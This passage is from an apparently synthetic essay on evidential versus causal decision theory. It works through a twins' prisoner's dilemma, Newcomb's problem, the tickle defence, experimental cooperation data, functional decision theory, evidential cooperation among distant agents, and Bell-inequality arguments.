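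Under causal decision theory, A evaluates each act only by what it would cause. Nothing A does can affect B, so A must use the same probability p that B cooperates for both acts. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for any value of p.

We can also describe the disagreement in terms of the hidden state. If u(a, s) is A's expected payoff from act a in state s, the evidential value V and the causal value U are

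V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) u(a, s) and U(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

| | Trusting | Wary | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.54 | 2.5 |

Cooperating is evidence of a trusting upbringing and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, while defecting lowers it to 0.1. The evidential values use these revised probabilities. The causal values use 0.5 for both acts, because A can no longer change the upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* attributes this kind of formula for causal values to Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. In Lewis's version, each state is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts.

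Now suppose A finds a diary that reveals how the twins were brought up. A's choice is then no longer evidence about the state, so the two theories agree that A should defect. Defecting beats cooperating by 3.7 to 2.7 if the twins are trusting and by 1.3 to 0.3 if they are wary. An evidential agent therefore cooperates before reading the diary, even though it knows it would defect after reading it, whatever the diary revealed.

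### Newcomb's problem and the size of the correlation

The twins' dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the opaque box, while causal decision theory favours taking both.

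*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives an argument for taking both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would recommend taking both whatever it contained, so the agent can follow this advice without hearing it. The twins' diary has the same role as the friend. An evidential agent may even pay to avoid such information. If the twins cooperated with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, A's expected payoff would be 2.715 from cooperating without reading the diary, but only 2.5 on average from reading it and then defecting.

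The usual argument on the other side is that evidential agents end up richer. Among many pairs of twins like these, cooperators average 2.46 and defectors 1.54. Lewis replied, about Newcomb's problem, that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." In the twins' case, cooperators do better on average only because more of them have a trusting twin. Among agents with the same upbringing, defectors always do better by 1. Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is over which one should guide a choice.

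The correlation needed to justify cooperating depends on the payoffs. Cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B does, while B's cooperation raises it by 3. If A is an evidential agent, it therefore cooperates when the probability that B cooperates is more than 1/3 higher in absolute terms given A's cooperation than given A's defection. In the example, the difference is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

The same division works for other problems. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper's *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* describes a small version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a personality tester, one box holds $50 and the other holds up to $1,000. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency* includes a game, based on one by Douglas Hofstadter, in which each of 20 players can either give every other player $2 or take $5.

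| Problem | Certain cost of the cooperative act | Value of the state it indicates | Increase in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Hofstadter's game | $5 | $38 if all the others cooperate | 0.13 |
| Small Newcomb problem | $50 | $1,000 | 0.05 |
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |

An evidential agent will therefore take one box in Newcomb's original problem even if the predictor is barely better than chance, but fairly similar people may still defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

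### Knowing the causes of one's own choice

Evidential decision theory seems most clearly wrong in medical cases. In the textbook chapter's example, smoking does not cause cancer, but one gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for others, so smoking has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining has a value of −2, even though abstaining would not change anyone's genes.

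Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, argued that evidential decision theory, properly applied, gives the same answer as causal decision theory in such cases. Eells also thought that this answer was correct, and that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The defence goes roughly as follows:

1. A shared cause can affect a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs, desires and deliberation.
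2. The agent knows these reasons.
3. Given the reasons, the choice is therefore no further evidence about the cause.
4. Given the cause and the reasons, the choice is independent of the outcome it seemed to predict.

By the contraction rule, steps 3 and 4 imply that the choice is independent of the outcome given the reasons alone. Someone who already feels the desire to smoke has evidence of a bad outcome, and lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

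Suppose the twins' upbringing affects their choices through an inclination that A can notice before acting. If A feels inclined to cooperate, B cooperates with probability 0.82 whatever A does, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 3.46. If A feels inclined to defect, cooperating is worth 0.54 and defecting 1.54. An evidential agent who notices its inclination therefore defects in both cases. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes a version of this reasoning in which the agent works out which act looks best, treats its own leaning towards that act as new evidence, and calculates again.

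Step 4 assumes that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, an assumption that Cartwright's factory seemed to refute. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended the evidential theory by replacing this assumption with assumptions about rational deliberation. If the shared cause can affect the choice only through the agent's reasons, then knowing those reasons screens off the choice from the outcome, even if knowing the cause does not.

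The main objection is that agents may not do what they decided to do. Bas van Fraassen imagined twins whose slips of this kind are correlated. Suppose both twins have decided to defect, and A knows this and all the reasons for it. There is still a 10% chance that they slip and cooperate, and they only slip together. If A cooperates, B is certain to cooperate too, so cooperating has an evidential value of 3, against 1 for defecting. A's self-knowledge doesn't remove this correlation, because the slips don't come from A's reasons.

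Eells and Sober answered that a rational agent should regard the direction of a slip as random with respect to the outcome. They argued that if A believed its act would match B's however its deliberation ended, A would have no use for a theory of rational choice. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replied that this is true only in extreme cases. When a decision usually leads to the intended act, deliberation has a point, and evidential decision theory can still give the wrong advice. Armendt's reply seems right for the twins who slip 10% of the time.

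People often do not know their own reasons, and Armendt doubts that practical rationality requires them to. The defence also changes the problem. If both twins examine their inclinations and reason as Eells suggests, they always defect, whereas the twins in the original table cooperate half the time. The defence may show that fully self-aware agents rarely face such problems, but it does not help less self-aware agents who do.

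### One's own choice as a sample of one

An agent can treat its own choice as evidence without knowing anything about upbringing or genes. Psychologists had found that cooperators expect more cooperation from others than defectors do, and called this a false consensus effect. In 1990 Robyn Dawes argued that the expectation may be reasonable.

Suppose you have no idea what share θ of people cooperate, so you consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose also that you regard yourself as interchangeable with everyone else, as in de Finetti's theorem. Before you choose, you expect half of people to cooperate. Your own cooperation is one observation, and it makes high values of θ more likely. The expected share becomes

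E[θ²]/E[θ] = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

If you defect, the expected share of others who cooperate falls to 1/3. Two people can therefore start with the same beliefs, reason correctly, and still disagree about how cooperative others are.

With Dawes's numbers, an evidential agent in the twins' game is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2, and defecting is worth 4 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 2. In Hofstadter's game, the same beliefs clearly favour cooperating, at $25.33 against $17.67, because the agent's choice is evidence about 19 other people's choices.

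The effect shrinks quickly as you observe what others do. After you have observed n strangers, cooperating rather than defecting raises the expected share of cooperators by only 1/(n + 3). This difference is 1/4 after one stranger, already too small to justify cooperating in the twins' game, and 0.01 after 97. A confident prior belief about how many people cooperate shrinks the effect in the same way.

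Dawes's argument fails if you are not interchangeable with the others from your own point of view. For example, if you chose by tossing a coin, or know that someone paid you to cooperate, your choice is not evidence about theirs. People also seem to infer more from their own choices than the argument supports. In 1994 Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found that people gave their own response more weight than a stranger's, although each is a sample of one.

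Dawes's estimate, even when correct, does not determine whether to cooperate. A causal decision theorist can agree that cooperators should expect more cooperation from others than defectors should, and still defect.

### What people do when the other's choice is unknown

In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky compared how people choose when they know the other player's choice and when they don't. Eighty Princeton students played a series of games on a computer, each against a different opponent they never met. Each student played six prisoner's dilemmas in three versions. In one version, the student did not know the opponent's choice. In the other two, the computer revealed that the opponent had cooperated or had defected. The experimenters scattered the versions among other games so that students would treat each one as new.

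Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know. In about a quarter of the sets of three games, one for each condition, the student defected when they knew the opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not.

If people chose under uncertainty as they would after learning the opponent's choice, their cooperation rate when that choice was unknown would be an average of the two rates when it was known, and so would lie between 3% and 16%. The observed pattern fits an evidential agent. While the opponent's choice is unknown, one's own cooperation is evidence that the opponent cooperates too, but once the choice is known, one's own choice provides no further evidence about it. In one of the games, mutual cooperation gave each player 75 points and mutual defection gave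 each 30, while a lone defector got 85 and the other player 25. An evidential agent would cooperate here if it expected to match the opponent more than 57% of the time.

Shafir and Tversky offered a related explanation, quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the opponent's, although they would deny believing this. They also reported in that article a version of Newcomb's problem with real money, in which 65% of 40 students took only one box. But students may also have cooperated because they did not think through each possibility separately, or because mutual cooperation looked like the best outcome for the pair. The cooperation rates alone do not distinguish these explanations. A better test would vary how similar the opponent seemed, since only evidential reasoning depends directly on similarity.

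Other researchers have repeated the comparison, including Rachel Croson in 1999, Shu Li and John Taplin in 2002, and Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues in 2006. The table shows the percentage who cooperated.

| Study | Opponent known to defect | Opponent known to cooperate | Opponent's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
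| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

Cooperation was most common under uncertainty in all four studies, but the difference was only two percentage points in Croson's study and six in Li and Taplin's. In those two studies, people who expected others to cooperate and wanted to return the favour could account for most of the cooperation under uncertainty. Only the original study and the one from 2006 show a large effect that this cannot explain.

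### Dependency equilibria

If both players treat their own choices as evidence, we need to know which of their beliefs are compatible. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers a different act assumes the others' acts would stay the same, so the twins in the prisoner's dilemma must defect. Spohn's dependency equilibrium instead requires each act a player might perform to have the highest expected payoff conditional on performing it.

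The two-firm table is not a dependency equilibrium of the twins' game. It gives both acts positive probability, but cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.54, so evidential agents would never defect if they believed the table. The beliefs that Dawes's argument produces do form an equilibrium, because they make the two acts equally good. They give probability 1/3 to both agents cooperating, 1/3 to both defecting and 1/6 to each mixed result.

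Both twins cooperating with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium, but we can't condition on defecting if it has probability zero. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, explains that Spohn's definition handles this with a sequence of distributions that give every act positive probability. Suppose the twins cooperate together with probability 1 − ε and defect together with probability ε. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1 for every positive ε, and also in the limit as ε goes to zero.

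One objection to dependency equilibrium is that its definition allows too many outcomes. Spohn proved for two players that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and Treutlein extended the result to many players with private information. The proof gives each player a convenient belief, that if they depart from the proposed outcome, the others will play the Nash equilibrium. With such beliefs, almost any mutually beneficial arrangement is stable, including ones nobody has reason to expect.

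Spohn limits this freedom by requiring that earlier interaction between the players be a common cause of their acts. A causal decision theorist can object that the interaction is over, so defecting now cannot change its effect on the other player. In a 2012 paper on Newcomb's problem, Spohn replies that the causal picture should include the agent's decision as well as the act. The decision comes before the act and may cause both the act and the prediction. This reply works if the other player or the predictor responds to the decision, but not for twins whose only connection is an upbringing that ended years ago.

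### A shared computation as the state

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, treats the agent's own reasoning as the shared state. The Effective Altruism Foundation explains that an agent following the theory evaluates an act by considering what would happen if every relevant instance of its decision procedure produced that act. If the twins are two copies of one program with the same input, they must produce the same output. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the program should cooperate.

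The twins' diary cannot refute this reasoning. A could learn about an upbringing before choosing, but A can learn the output of its own decision procedure only by running it, and at that point A has chosen. A's deliberation also determines the state, whereas evidential decision theory treats A's choice only as evidence about the state.

For the same reason, the probability of 0.82 alone does not determine what functional decision theory recommends. Suppose it arises because each twin runs the same procedure and carries out its output correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors. Outputting "cooperate" is then worth 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.80 to each twin and outputting "defect" is worth 1.20, so the procedure should output "cooperate". But if the correlation comes only from upbringing, and A's present reasoning has no counterpart in B, A gains nothing by cooperating and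 should defect. An agent following the theory would also smoke in the gene example, because a gene is not a copy of the smoker's deliberation.

It is often unclear whether two agents run the same procedure. William MacAskill objected in 2019 that the function a physical system computes depends on how we interpret its output. Two calculators that print the same marks compute different functions if their users read the marks differently. Source code largely answers this question for two copies of a program, but not for two people who think alike. The Effective Altruism Foundation says that even for programs, the theory needs a rigorous account of similarity.

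The calculation also requires the agent to consider something impossible. If the procedure in fact outputs "defect", then "the procedure outputs 'cooperate'" is mathematically false, and it is hard to say what would follow from it. Defenders can answer that agents with limited computing power already have to reason about mathematical claims without knowing whether they are true, such as claims about a distant digit of π. However, this analogy does not provide a method for doing the calculation. The Foundation mentions one theory that assigns probabilities to such claims, but adds that it has flaws when agents use it to make decisions.

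Functional decision theory also gives strange advice when an agent knows what the state has already produced. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an agent who follows the theory and sees the million still leaves the thousand behind. Defenders of the theory reply that such agents usually find the million there. A causal decision theorist can accept that it pays to become such an agent beforehand and still consider it irrational to leave the thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position for the original problem.

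### Cooperation among distant agents

Treutlein applies evidential reasoning to a much larger group. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents we can never contact who reason like us but have different values. If they cooperate when we do, everyone may gain by giving some weight to the others' values. Treutlein treats the agents' values and circumstances as private information and describes their beliefs about one another's choices by a joint distribution.

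In one example, agents have one of two sets of values, each equally common. An agent can compromise, which gives every agent 2, or pursue its own values, which gives 3 to itself and to everyone who shares them but nothing to the rest. Agents with the same values always act alike. If the two groups also always act alike, an agent with m others can expect 2 + 2m from compromising and 3 + 1.5m from pursuing its own values. Compromising is therefore worse with one other agent (4 versus 4.5) but better with ten (22 versus 18).

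The correlation between the groups does not have to be perfect. With ten others, compromising is better if it raises the other group's probability of compromising by more than 0.6. The difference of 0.64 from the two-firm table is just enough, giving 20.2 for compromising and 19.8 for not compromising. As the number of agents grows, the required difference falls to 0.5. It does not fall to zero, because an agent's choice is also evidence about others who share its values, and compromising means giving up their full support.

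Beliefs about who else exists matter as much as the correlation between decisions. An agent who is certain that everyone shares its values has nobody to trade with. When resources produce value in proportion to their square root, Treutlein finds that the gains from trade are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that another agent has different values, so halving that probability cuts the gains to about a quarter.

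Treutlein gives two answers to the objection that distant agents have no common cause that could link their choices. The dependence may be logical, arising from the similarity of their decision procedures, or we can regard this similarity as an abstract common cause. This makes the proposal coherent but does not determine how strong the correlation is. Treutlein's open problems include how to assess such dependence between humans, who have no source code to compare, and which agents count as similar.

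Even agents who were sure of the dependence would have to choose among many compromises. Treutlein suggests that they might all settle on a standard bargaining solution because its simple axioms make it stand out. But a smaller group may do better without the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get payoffs of 5, 5 and 15 without cooperation. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, which lowers the third agent's payoff to 5. No compromise gives the first two 8 each and the third at least 15. Treutlein presents the model as a contribution to theory, and these gaps are good reasons not to base practical decisions on it yet.

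### Causal decision theory and Bell's assumptions

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, noticed that the causal formula has the same form as the condition for separable choices. A causal agent averages over hidden states with the same weights whatever act it considers, and assumes that, given the state, events it cannot influence do not depend on its act. Bell-type inequalities follow from these assumptions, so the agent must expect a CHSH score of at most 2, but entangled particles reach about 2.83. Cavalcanti concludes that a causal agent may bet against results that physicists routinely observe.

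The argument uses a game show in which Alice, in Amsterdam, has a row of sealed boxes and Bob, the host, has a matching row in Brisbane. Alice presses a red or a green button on each of her boxes, while her friend Charlie presses buttons at random on Bob's. Every box releases a marble marked +1 or −1. Alice can refuse to play and take $1,000, or she can play and win a million dollars if the CHSH score for the whole row exceeds 2.8. Almost everyone who has played has won, and Bob explains that the boxes were made with some foreknowledge of which buttons the players would press.

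If Alice reasons causally, she treats the marbles' numbers as fixed before she acts and ignores any correlation between them and her choice of buttons, so she calculates a score of at most 2 and takes the $1,000. Earlier winners do not change her mind, because Bob's explanation already accounts for their success. An evidential agent plays and almost certainly wins. A physicist could run the same game with entangled particles, and then nobody could learn the hidden state in advance. This blocks Eells's defence, which depends on the agent knowing what causes its choice.

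How a causal agent should bet on real particles depends on what it believes causes their correlations. If a measurement on one particle influences the other instantly, or if present choices influence the past, the causal probabilities match the quantum ones. They differ under superdeterminism, the hypothesis that a hidden state is correlated with the experimenters' choices of measurement. Cavalcanti argues that they also differ if the correlations have no causal explanation.

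Cavalcanti claims that any positive credence in such hypotheses is enough to make a causal agent lose, because it lowers the expected score below the quantum value and Bob can set the winning line between the two. This step seems mistaken. Alice's prize depends on whether the score passes the line, not on its expected value. If she gives superdeterminism a credence of 1%, she still thinks she has a 99% chance of winning, so she should play. To exploit her doubt, Bob would have to raise the safe payment above $990,000.

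Arif Ahmed and Adam Caulton made a similar argument in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014). Their bets concern two devices with three settings each. The devices always give the same result when their settings match, but give different results three quarters of the time when their settings differ. No fixed set of results can produce this pattern, for the same reason that Suppes and Zanotti's three firms had no joint distribution.

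Koberinski and colleagues reply to Ahmed and Caulton, and say the reply largely applies to Cavalcanti too. They argue that causal decision theory needs only the chances of outcomes given acts, and that these can include lawlike correlations that have no causal explanation. Experiments give overwhelming evidence that the chances are the quantum ones, so a causal agent should bet according to them, just as an evidential agent does. Anyone, including an evidential decision theorist, who insists that the probabilities must factorise will lose. Schwarz similarly objects that Ahmed's assumptions about chance are ones Bell refuted in 1964. Ahmed had noted, however, that one could keep these assumptions by denying that chances match long-run frequencies.

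This reply is convincing if the correlations have no causal explanation, since a causal decision theorist has no reason to expect a score of 2 from particles that have never produced it. It is less convincing for superdeterminism, where the hidden state is correlated with Alice's choice of buttons, just as the contents of the opaque box are correlated with the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent who believed in superdeterminism would have to refuse the bet, or explain why it ignores the correlation in Newcomb's problem but not here.
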